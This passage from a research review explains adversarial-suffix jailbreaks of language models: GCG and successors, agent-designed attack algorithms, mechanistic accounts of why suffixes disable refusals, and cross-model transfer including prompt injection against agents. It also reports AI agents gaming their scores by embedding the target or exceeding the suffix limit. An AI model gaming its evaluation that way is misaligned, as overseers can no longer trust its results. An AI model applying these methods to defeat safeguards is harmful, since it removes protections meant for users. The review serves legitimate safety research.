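A GCG run tests huge numbers of suffixes and normally returns only the one with the lowest loss. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) kept and tried every candidate. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the lowest-loss suffix worked for 20% of 30 requests, while at least one candidate worked for 77%. Many low-loss suffixes failed because the first word of the target was still unlikely, so the model began with a refusal.

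Liao and Sun used the successful suffixes to train another language model, also called AmpleGCG, which reads a request and writes suffixes for it. According to *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), a follow-up, the training data contain 200 successful suffixes for each request, which stops the easiest requests from dominating. The compute-intensive GCG runs are needed only once. After training, AmpleGCG can write 200 suffixes for a new request in about four seconds.

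Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, at least one of the 200 suffixes worked for 99 of 100 new requests, even though 56 of these requests came from a group on which every GCG candidate had failed. A single suffix is much less reliable. On average, only about 11 of the 200 worked, and with 50 tries per request the success rate was 83%.

Such figures are hard to compare between papers. Mu and colleagues report 93% for AmpleGCG on the same model, using a pool of 100 candidates and 20-token suffixes. This agrees with Liao and Sun's own figure for 100 tries. Jia and colleagues report 28%, but they may have allowed fewer tries, and they also checked the replies by hand.

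### Aiming for a whole reply

All these methods still aim at a chosen opening, or just its first word. Geisler and colleagues instead try to maximise the average score that a judge gives to the model's whole reply:

$$\max_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x,\, s)}\big[R(y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $s$ the suffix, $y$ a reply and $R(y)$ the judge's score, between 0 and 1. If the scores are well calibrated, this average is the probability of getting a harmful reply.

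The program can't score every possible reply, so it uses up to four at each step: the usual affirmative opening, which gives the search somewhere to start, the model's most likely reply, a random reply and, once the search has found one, a reply that the judge considers harmful. It compares each score with the average of the others. Suppose the kitchen assistant's four replies are a real bread recipe that scores 0.9 and three refusals that score 0.1 each. The recipe is 0.8 above the average of the refusals, while each refusal is about 0.27 below the average of the other three replies. The search then favours suffixes that make the recipe more likely and the refusals less likely, in proportion to these differences. This technique comes from REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

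Geisler and colleagues tested both objectives on 200 requests, keeping GCG's other settings unchanged. The new objective raised the success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B and from 63% to 87% on Gemma 1.1 7B. On Llama 3 8B, they also replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random token swaps and used the new objective to choose among them. This version beat ordinary GCG by a large margin, so the better objective helped more than the gradient on that model.

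The same judge guided the search and scored the final replies, so some of the gain could come from exploiting the judge's errors. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic sign of this in randomly chosen examples.

### AI agents as attack designers

People designed all of these methods. In March 2026, *Claudini* reported the results of having AI agents design new ones. An agent, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, received a library of 33 existing methods and their results. It wrote a new algorithm to search for suffixes, rather than writing suffixes itself, then tested the algorithm, read the score and tried again, adding each attempt to the library. Every method had the same compute budget, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation.

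In the main experiment, an algorithm had to find a 15-token suffix that would make a model produce ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The model received no other text. Random tokens have no meaning for the search to exploit, and the model has no particular reason to refuse them, so the task mainly measures the quality of the search. The agent ran 100 experiments on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, moving to the next model when progress stalled.

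New methods often look good because researchers compare them with old ones that nobody has tuned. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers took the 25 best existing methods and used a standard tuning program to try 100 combinations of settings for each. The agent overtook the best tuned method by its sixth experiment and eventually reached a loss about ten times lower. These results come from the targets used in development. On new targets, the average losses over five models, two of which the agent had never worked on, were as follows (lower is better):

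| Method | Published settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| MAC (momentum) | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| Jia and colleagues' I-GCG | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| Mask-GCG | 5.62 | 5.18 |
| Random search | 12.33 | not reported |
| BEAST | 13.58 | not reported |
| Best existing method | 3.23 | 2.51 |
| Best agent-designed methods | – | 1.85 |

At its published settings, the best existing method was only about as good as a tuned version of GCG, so much of the apparent progress since 2023 could have come from tuning the original method. The comparison covers only the core search. The researchers removed the handwritten prompts, judges and special treatment of the first word that several methods depend on, so a method that scored poorly may still be effective at jailbreaking.

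The agent-designed methods had the lowest losses on only three of the five models. On Llama-2-7B, tuned GCG did better than all of them, even though the agent had practised on that model. ADC, a continuous method from 2024, did best on Gemma-2-2B using its published settings.

Access to the library greatly improved the agents' results. When Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and an internet connection, the best loss it reached in development was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had all 33 methods. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the corresponding losses were 6.03 and 1.06. In its most successful line of work, Opus combined two of its own variants of ADC with a gradient-rescaling technique from another existing method, then tuned the result over dozens of rounds. Most of the agents' progress came from this kind of recombination. Their few new ideas were mostly ways to escape when a search gets stuck, such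 as replacing some tokens at random.

The agents also found ways to improve their scores without improving the search. GPT-5.5 put the target into the starting suffix, which was longer than the target. This lowered the loss, and the researchers excluded it from the main comparison. In another run, Claude improved its scores by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and restarting from earlier solutions, which didn't help on new targets.

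The legitimate improvements carried over to real attacks. Agent-designed methods reached success rates of up to 80% against an OpenAI safeguard model, on which no existing method exceeded 50%. They also did better than existing methods in prompt injection tests on Meta models trained to resist such attacks.

### What an old test result is worth

The weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat haven't changed since Meta released them in July 2023, yet the success rate on single requests rose from 56% with GCG to 100% with I-GCG in less than a year. A low success rate with GCG therefore doesn't show whether a model would resist the methods of 2026.

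The best method on Gemma-2-2B was not the best on Llama-2-7B, so comparing models with a single attack, even with the same settings, may make one model look safer merely because the attack suits the other.

GCG is still a standard reference point. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (October 2026) presents it as a representative token-level attack. *Claudini* proposes a much tougher test, under which a claim of robustness is credible only if the defence has withstood attacks that agents developed specifically against it.

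## Why can a meaningless string switch off a refusal?

GCG and its successors only lower a loss, so they can find a string that works without revealing why. Researchers have since looked inside models for the reason and found weak points in the first words of the reply, in one direction among the model's internal activations, and in the model's attention to the request.

### Refusals that depend on the opening words

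Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, use the term "shallow alignment" for the weakness mentioned earlier, that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. To test the effect of such an opening by itself, the researchers added a refusal to the start of replies from base models, which have had no safety training. Starting the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama-2-7B base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. People who write such an apology rarely go on to help, and a base model has learned that pattern from ordinary text.

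Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making an apology the likely opening. Let $y$ be a harmful reply to a request $x$, and let $y_1$ be its first token. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_{>1} \mid x, y_1)$$

Suppose training pushes the first factor down to 0.0001 and leaves the second at 0.9 (invented numbers). The harmful reply is now very unlikely, but an attacker who can force the first token will get the rest 90% of the time. Qi and colleagues explain why training rarely changes the second factor. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to comply and then refuse halfway. In reinforcement learning, the model gets scores only for replies it produces itself, and once these nearly always begin with an apology, there are almost no harmful beginnings left to penalise.

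Measurements on harmful answers confirmed that chat models differ from their base models mainly in the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues then tried prefilling, or writing the start of the model's reply for it. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time after five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% of the time after 40.

Qi and colleagues also deepened the safety training by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. Prefilling, which only forces the opening of a reply, then succeeded less than 5% of the time. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench, but only from 36.5% to 18.4% on the researchers' own set of requests. Shallow training therefore makes suffixes more effective, but prefilling lost much more of its power than GCG did, which suggests that a suffix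 does more than force an opening.

Shallowness also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard preference training did. Much of the gain was deep in the reply, and the resulting models resisted prefilling better.

Kwon (2026) argues in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* that the forced words have such a strong effect because language models tend to continue text consistently. Prefilling the reply with "Sure, here is" cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate from 100% to 3%. The model's activations still marked the requests as harmful, but the prefill could not have changed this because the model processes the request first. When Kwon stopped the early part of the reply from attending to the prefilled words, much of the harmful content disappeared. In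 a base model without safety training, the same change reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. Most of Kwon's models have between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, although the base-model result also held at seven billion.

### A direction for refusal

At every layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers, its activation. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to recognisable features of the text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the instruction, and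 subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} a(x)$$

Here $H$ is the harmful set, $B$ the harmless set and $a(x)$ the activation for instruction $x$. Each pair of layer and template token gives its own $r$. The researchers kept the one that affected refusal most while changing the model's other behaviour least.

They then edited the activations in two ways. Ablation removes the part of each activation along the direction, at every layer and token. The edited activation is $a' = a - (\hat r \cdot a)\,\hat r$, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. With ablation, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests and gave unsafe answers. Addition, $a' = a + r$ at a single layer, made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.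 This is causal evidence because changing one component removed or produced refusals.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how a suffix could do the same. Suppose the kitchen assistant's average activation is (5, 3) for questions about bread and (1, 0) for other cooking questions. The refusal direction is the difference, (4, 3), which has length 5, so $\hat r$ is (0.8, 0.6). A request for a loaf recipe has the activation (6, 2), and its component along the direction is 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 6.0. Ablation would subtract 6.0 × (0.8, 0.6) and leave (1.2, −1.6), whose component is zero. An attacker who can only type a prompt can't do that, but the suffix tokens also affect the activation. If they move it to (3, −2), the component drops to 1.2, close to the average of 0.8 for other cooking questions. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward Understanding the Transferability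 of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* that suffixes that cause a larger drop also tend to work on more requests and models.

Arditi and colleagues observed such a drop, but their evidence on suffixes is correlational and much more limited than their evidence on refusal. They tested one suffix on one model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. Over 128 harmful requests, the component stayed high when they appended random tokens and fell to about its level on harmless requests when they appended the adversarial suffix.

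In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues collected successful prompts from GCG and three other attacks on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, then reset the refusal component to its average value for harmful requests without an attack. All four attacks largely stopped working. But Arditi and colleagues had already shown that a high refusal component makes a model refuse even a question about yoga, so the refusals may be little evidence of what the attacks had done. The test shows that these attacks can't overcome a high refusal component, but it is weaker evidence that they work only by lowering it. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) measured a similar harmfulness direction and found that the jailbreaks that lowered this component most were not the ones that succeeded most often.

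Cakar and colleagues instead searched for suffixes that directly minimise the refusal component, with no target opening. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, their best version removed refusal phrases from 91% of replies, but two AI judges rated only 9% and 1% of the replies harmful. A suffix can evidently remove refusal phrases without eliciting a harmful answer. Ablation removed the phrases from 98% of replies, and the judges rated 54% and 62% harmful. The suffix searches ran for only 200 steps, and ordinary GCG produced no harmful replies in that many steps, so a longer search might have done better.

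More than one direction can control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for such directions and found several independent ones in the same model. They also found cones, in which any mixture of a few basic directions works as long as none has a negative weight. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons and refusing because the model lacks an ability, but steering along any of them had much the same effect, trading missed refusals against unnecessary ones. So a single direction can be enough to switch refusal off, although the model represents refusal in a more complicated way.

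It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless requests, and they acknowledge that the direction may represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same subtraction on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but sorts requests by whether the model refused them. According to research summarised in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), models represent harmfulness at the tokens of the instruction and refusal at the tokens after it, so an attack can weaken the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) found this pattern for DAN, a well-known handwritten jailbreak. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal became active.

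### Attention drawn away from the request

A suffix can influence the reply only through attention, the mechanism by which each token collects information from earlier ones. A model has many attention heads, each of which does this separately. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. They found that, at the last token before the reply, these heads normally attend to the harmful request. When they added the one suffix they studied, the heads attended mostly to the suffix.

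*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* examined this on a much larger scale, using 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B taken from 300 GCG runs and their intermediate steps. Most of the suffixes worked on more than the single request they were built for. The researchers looked for what the stronger ones had in common.

To find out how a suffix takes effect, the researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and stopped the template tokens just before the reply from attending to the suffix. Nearly every attack then failed. When they instead blocked the suffix's influence on later tokens, attacks failed only occasionally. They then repeated the test with an affirmative opening already written into the reply. For most suffixes, the first block still made over 60% of the attacks fail. A suffix therefore does more than get the model to say "Sure", so shallow alignment can't be the whole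 explanation.

In a further test, they paired a failed attack with a successful one on the same request and copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. In most of the 300 pairs, the failed attack then succeeded, even though its text hadn't changed. Together, the two interventions are the best causal evidence so far of how suffixes work, because they directly change the suffix's influence.

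The researchers measured the strength of that influence with a dominance score. The attention output $o$ at the last template token is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens. If $o_S$ is the part that comes from the suffix, its score is

$$D_S = \frac{o_S \cdot o}{\lVert o \rVert^2}$$

The scores of all the parts add up to 1. In an invented example, if the suffix contributes (1.8, 0.5) and the request contributes (0.2, −0.5), the total output is (2, 0) and their scores are 0.9 and 0.1. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers, these suffixes supplied nearly all of the output.

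Suffixes with more dominance also worked on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the correlation was 0.55 in the layer the researchers chose for the comparison, and it reached 0.62 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The pattern held when they used only attempts that the model had refused, so dominance isn't simply a by-product of success.

They also changed the suffix's influence directly. When they rewarded GCG for drawing attention to the suffix, the average success rate of a suffix across requests rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2-2B and from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. When they weakened the strongest 1% of contributions from user text to the template tokens, GCG's success rate on a set of test prompts fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma2-2B and to 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. This weakening lowered the models' scores on tests of ordinary usefulness by at most about two percentage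 points.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that these template tokens matter so much because the markers that open the assistant's turn carry an unusually clear signal of whether the text is harmful. When the researchers reinserted the markers partway through a reply, the signal was much clearer at the markers than at the reply's own tokens.

### Putting the string first

Tokens attend only to what comes before them, so a suffix can't alter the activations of the request itself. A string placed before the request can. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, adapted GCG to optimise such prefixes and compared them with suffixes on 100 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The success rates were:

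| Model | String before the request | String after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |

Suffixes worked better than prefixes on four of the five models, but only on Mistral by a wide margin. Testing only suffixes would have made Qwen look considerably safer than it is. Strings can also work in a position they weren't optimised for. When Eddoubi and colleagues tried each Vicuna prefix in both positions, the share that worked in at least one rose from 83% to 99%. Some of that gain may come simply from trying twice.

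An adversarial string can succeed without drawing the model's attention away from the harmful request. In suffix attacks, the later layers attended more to the adversarial string, but in successful prefix attacks, attention in most layers stayed on the request.

It may still be necessary for suffixes. Eddoubi and colleagues measured how much the tokens of the target opening attended to each part of the prompt, not what the suffix contributes to the template tokens. A prefix might also change the activations of the request, in which case a model could attend to the request and still be influenced by the prefix. Eddoubi and colleagues observed attention without intervening on it, so their results can't settle this.

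### One mechanism or several?

For suffixes, the explanations could describe successive steps of one process, in which the suffix dominates the template tokens, the refusal component at those tokens stays low, the reply opens with agreement, and the model continues as it would after any such opening. Arditi and colleagues observed the first two steps together in the single suffix they studied. But the causal tests of the separate steps used different models and attacks, and the dominance score's relation to the refusal direction still needs study, according to the paper that introduced the score.

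Most of these results also come from small models. The dominance experiments stop at eight billion parameters, as do those of Yu and colleagues. Only the ablation and addition tests reach 72 billion. Arditi and colleagues built the ablation into the weights of several models and tested them without a system prompt on 159 harmful requests. The edit succeeded on 79.9% of requests for Llama-2 7B and 62.9% for the 70-billion-parameter version. For Qwen, the rates were 74.8% at seven billion parameters and 79.2% at 72 billion. Ablation can therefore switch off refusals in large models too, but editing weights is far more powerful than adding twenty tokens, so these figures don't show that a suffix could lower the refusal component of a 70-billion-parameter model as far.

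### Strings that carry instructions

A suffix that looks meaningless to a person may still carry information that a model can use. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) optimised suffixes on two sets of harmless examples, one with ordinary questions answered point by point and the other with ordinary questions answered as poems. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, each suffix produced its style of answer for nearly 90% of new harmless questions. When the researchers attached the suffixes to harmful requests from AdvBench, the point-by-point suffix drew harmful answers 67.8% of the time, although nobody had optimised it to break a refusal.

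The poem suffix never succeeded, so controlling the style of a reply is not enough to defeat a refusal on this model. One possible reason is that a refusal fits more easily into verse than into a list of steps, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this. On Mistral-7B, which has weaker safety training, both suffixes worked, with success rates of 88.3% and 66.8%.

Suffixes optimised to break refusals can also change the style or language of the answer. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) describes one that made Llama-2-7B-Chat set out its answers as proofs, whatever the question. Yu and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3-8B to refuse even with the refusal direction removed. A GCG suffix containing the Italian word for "Italian" jailbroke this model, which replied in Italian. They suspect that the change of language helped, because they had computed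 the direction from ordinary English instructions.

When Zhao and colleagues attached their own jailbreaking suffixes to harmless questions, several produced replies in a distinct style, such as text that resembled basic programming, but some produced no style the researchers could identify. Those suffixes may carry no feature, or one that the researchers failed to recognise.

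## Do strings found on one model work on others?

GCG requires access to a model's weights, so an attacker targeting a closed model can run it on an open model and paste the resulting suffix into the closed one. If suffixes exploit patterns that many models learn, some should work on both. Published success rates for such transfers range from nearly zero to over 80%, depending on the source model, the target model and how success is defined.

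### The 2023 experiment

Zou and colleagues optimised three suffixes, each on 25 requests. Two came from separate runs on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and the third from a run that added the same two sizes of Guanaco. They then attached the suffixes to 388 other requests and sent these to five commercial models. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
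|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three joined into one long suffix | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Each suffix in turn until one works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The highest figures, in the last row, allow up to four attempts per request, counting a success if any of the three short suffixes or the long one worked. This fairly represents an attacker who can try again. For GPT-4, the combined success rate was 46.9%, while the best single suffix worked on 34.5% of requests.

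PaLM-2 had even more chances to fail. The researchers set the GPT and Claude models to always pick the most likely token, so each prompt produced one reply. For PaLM-2, they sampled tokens at random and counted a success if any of eight replies complied, so four suffixes gave up to 32 replies per request. If each reply had an independent 3.3% chance of complying, 32 replies would produce a success rate of about 66%. The suffixes still made a difference, since PaLM-2 never complied without one.

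Some attacks failed for reasons unrelated to safety training. The long suffix did worse on GPT-4 than the short ones because GPT-4 more often couldn't understand the input and asked what the user meant.

The suffixes also worked on several open models that weren't used in the search. The success rate was close to 100% on some, but much lower on ChatGLM-6B. These models have different vocabularies and so split the same text into different tokens, which means a suffix can evidently transfer even when its tokens differ from those found in the search. The result for Pythia-12B isn't very informative, because that model also complied nearly every time when the request simply asked it to start with "Sure, here's".

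### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer much more widely and found little of it. They optimised three suffixes on each of the three combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models that had produced transferable suffixes in 2023, then tried them on 13 open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They measured how much each suffix increased the share of replies that Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, classed as harmful. Averaged over the three suffixes, the increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. They tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests used to optimise them, which should have made success easier.

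The models that resisted best had all gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between replies. Models trained only to imitate example answers were usually easier to break, and some suffixes transferred to Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B. But suffixes sometimes failed on OpenChat-3.5-7B, even though it had no preference training for safety.

Meade and colleagues also ran the search on preference-trained models. Suffixes didn't transfer between Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat in either direction. This is weak evidence about transfer, because many of the suffixes barely worked on the model they were optimised on. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised that model's rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points. Two of the three suffixes optimised on both Llama models together produced no harmful replies from either.

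Luck in the search also matters. When Meade and colleagues repeated the universal attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the original scoring method, the best of their three suffixes worked on 59.7% of new requests and the average was 38.0%. Zou and colleagues had reported 84%. A different random choice of 25 requests could explain some of the gap. On Vicuna-7B, the repeat came much closer, with a best result of 93.3% compared with 98%.

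Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base Llama-2-7B model on conversations containing replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The fine-tuned model learned to refuse almost as well as the chat model, and gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks. But GCG broke it within the first few steps, while the chat model was much slower and harder to attack. The two models have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining, so the difference must come from later training rather than size. Preference training specifically may not be the cause, since Meta's safety training for the chat model could also have covered many more situations.

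Meade and colleagues point out that these results don't contradict those of 2023. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They dispute the broader claim that GCG reliably produces suffixes that work across models. The published version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), has a more cautious title and describes the suffixes as "not consistently transferable".

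### Similar models share weaknesses

GPT-3.5 went through preference training, yet it was the easiest of the commercial models to break in 2023. Zou and colleagues suggested this was because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it partly a copy of GPT-3.5. In computer vision, attacks transfer much better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. The attacks may therefore have succeeded less often on GPT-4 and Claude 2 only because those models were less like Vicuna. The researchers proposed testing this by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether suffixes from those copies transferred better.

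Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a version of this test on open models. They began by measuring how similarly two models represent ordinary text. They gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts, recorded its activations at the last token, and listed the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in that model's activation space. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of neighbour pairs for models A and B, then

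$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

If 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours were the same in both models, the similarity would be 50/150, or about 33%. The prompts are harmless, so the measure doesn't depend directly on how either model handles refusals.

The researchers compared all pairs of 20 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, using 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests. They measured a jailbreak's strength as the average score a judge gave to ten replies from the source model. A jailbreak's strength on the source model better predicted its success on the target model when the two models were more similar, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Most of this evidence comes from a fixed collection of mixed jailbreaks, so it may not apply equally to strings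 optimised by GCG.

Angell and colleagues then made models more alike by training a source model to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added some of the source model's own refusals to the training data so that it would still refuse. In one case, they trained Qwen-2.5 7B on answers from Llama-3.1 8B. Jailbreaks then transferred better to the target, including white-box attacks on the newly trained source model. This supports the explanation for GPT-3.5, because the experiment changed similarity directly instead of only observing it. An attacker could also prepare a better source model by asking a closed model thousands of harmless questions and training on the answers.

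The choice of source models also affects suffix generators such as AmpleGCG. *SALSA* (November 2026) trained one on suffixes from Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. With 100 tries per request, it broke GPT-3.5-Turbo for 99% of requests, and AmpleGCG-Plus did so for 98%. On GPT-4o, the success of AmpleGCG-Plus depended heavily on which models its training suffixes came from, and one version reached only 22%, also with 100 tries. Both GPT models were already old when *SALSA* appeared.

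### Too much optimisation

A suffix can get worse at transferring to other models while it gets better at attacking its source models. Zou and colleagues tracked the loss and the success rate on commercial models during one 500-step run on four Vicuna and Guanaco models. In the first half of the run, the loss fell sharply and success on the commercial models rose, but in the second half the loss flattened and success began to fall. They suspected that the search had started to overfit by exploiting peculiarities of the source models that other models don't share.

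The main results used the suffixes with the lowest loss, so stopping the search earlier might have produced higher transfer rates. But an attacker can't tell from the loss alone when to stop. They would have to save suffixes during the search and test them on the target, or on another model not used in the search.

*AnchorRep* (2026) found a similar pattern in transfer between requests when it compared 15 GCG suffixes from five source models. Suffixes with a loss of at least 1.5, which would normally count as failures, worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those with a lower loss. The most widely effective suffix worked on 93.1% of other requests and had a loss of 2.04. Fifteen suffixes are too few to establish a general rule. They also differed in source model and original request, and either difference could affect both the loss and the transfer rate.

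In a separate test on Mistral-7B, suffixes from only ten steps of GCG worked on 30% of new requests. Mistral-7B has weak safety training, so it might have answered some of those requests without a suffix.

### What transferable suffixes do inside a model

Ball and colleagues looked for properties that distinguish transferable suffixes from others. For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran GCG 100 times on each of Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which produced 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tested the suffixes on requests they had not been optimised for. A few suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but succeeded on others.

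The analysis uses each model's refusal direction. Let $a$ be the activation at the end of a request, $a_s$ the activation after the attacker adds a suffix, and $\hat v$ the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The suffix push is how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal:

$$\text{push} = (a - a_s)\cdot \hat v$$

The orthogonal shift is how far it moves the activation in all other directions combined:

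$$\text{shift}_\perp = \big\lVert (a_s - a) - \big((a_s - a)\cdot \hat v\big)\,\hat v \big\rVert$$

In the earlier kitchen assistant example, the refusal direction was (0.8, 0.6) and a suffix moved the activation from (6, 2) to (3, −2). The activation's component along the refusal direction fell from 6.0 to 1.2, so the push is 4.8. The movement has length 5, so the orthogonal shift is $\sqrt{5^2 - 4.8^2} = 1.4$. Nearly all of the movement is along the refusal direction.

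Ball and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 990,000 pairs of request and suffix per model. It predicts whether a suffix will work from the push, the orthogonal shift and the refusal component that the request has by itself. The coefficients were:

| Feature | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
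| Refusal component of the request | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |

A coefficient of $c$ means that raising a feature by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by $e^c$, if the other features are average. A push one standard deviation stronger multiplies the odds by about 2.9 on Llama-3.2-1B, which would raise a 1% chance of success to 2.8%, and by about 37 on Llama-2-7B, which would raise the same 1% to 27%. Push had the largest coefficient on every model except Vicuna, where the request's own refusal component had a larger one. The orthogonal shift had a positive coefficient on all four models when it was the only feature in the regression, but the sign varied once push was included. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a weak predictor of whether a suffix would transfer between them.

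The researchers measured push on the same requests whose outcomes the regression predicts. A model that is about to comply will probably show a weaker refusal signal whatever made it comply, so push could be partly a sign of success instead of its cause. To test for a causal effect, the researchers added a reward for push to GCG's loss on Llama-3.2-1B. The average success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but strong rewards made the suffixes worse. In a smaller test, rewarding the orthogonal shift raised the success rate from 1.5% to 2.7%. These gains are consistent with the regression, but they are small, and choosing the best of six settings probably exaggerates them.

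Suffixes found on Llama-3.2-1B worked on Qwen-2.5-3B more often than the reverse. For transfer from Llama to Qwen, push again predicted success, with a regression coefficient of 1.34. For transfer from Qwen to Llama, the regression had no significant predictors, probably because so few suffixes succeeded.

Ball and colleagues describe Llama as more strongly aligned than Qwen. A suffix that can overcome strong safety training may be more than enough to overcome weaker training. Llama is also smaller, with a third of Qwen's parameters, so size didn't determine which model was easier to break. But one pair of models isn't enough to tell whether strongly trained sources generally produce better suffixes, and Meade and colleagues found no such advantage when they used preference-trained models as sources.

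### From a small model to larger ones

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested transfer to much larger and newer models. Their experiment concerns prompt injection against AI agents instead of jailbreaking. They used GCG to optimise 15 tokens before the attacker's hidden instruction and 15 after it on Qwen3-4B. An attack succeeded only if the agent actually carried out the instruction in a simulated workplace, which a program checked. The researchers then tried the strings on other models, using 20 combinations of task and instruction for which the attack had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B. The success rates were:

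| Target model | Strings made for one task | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

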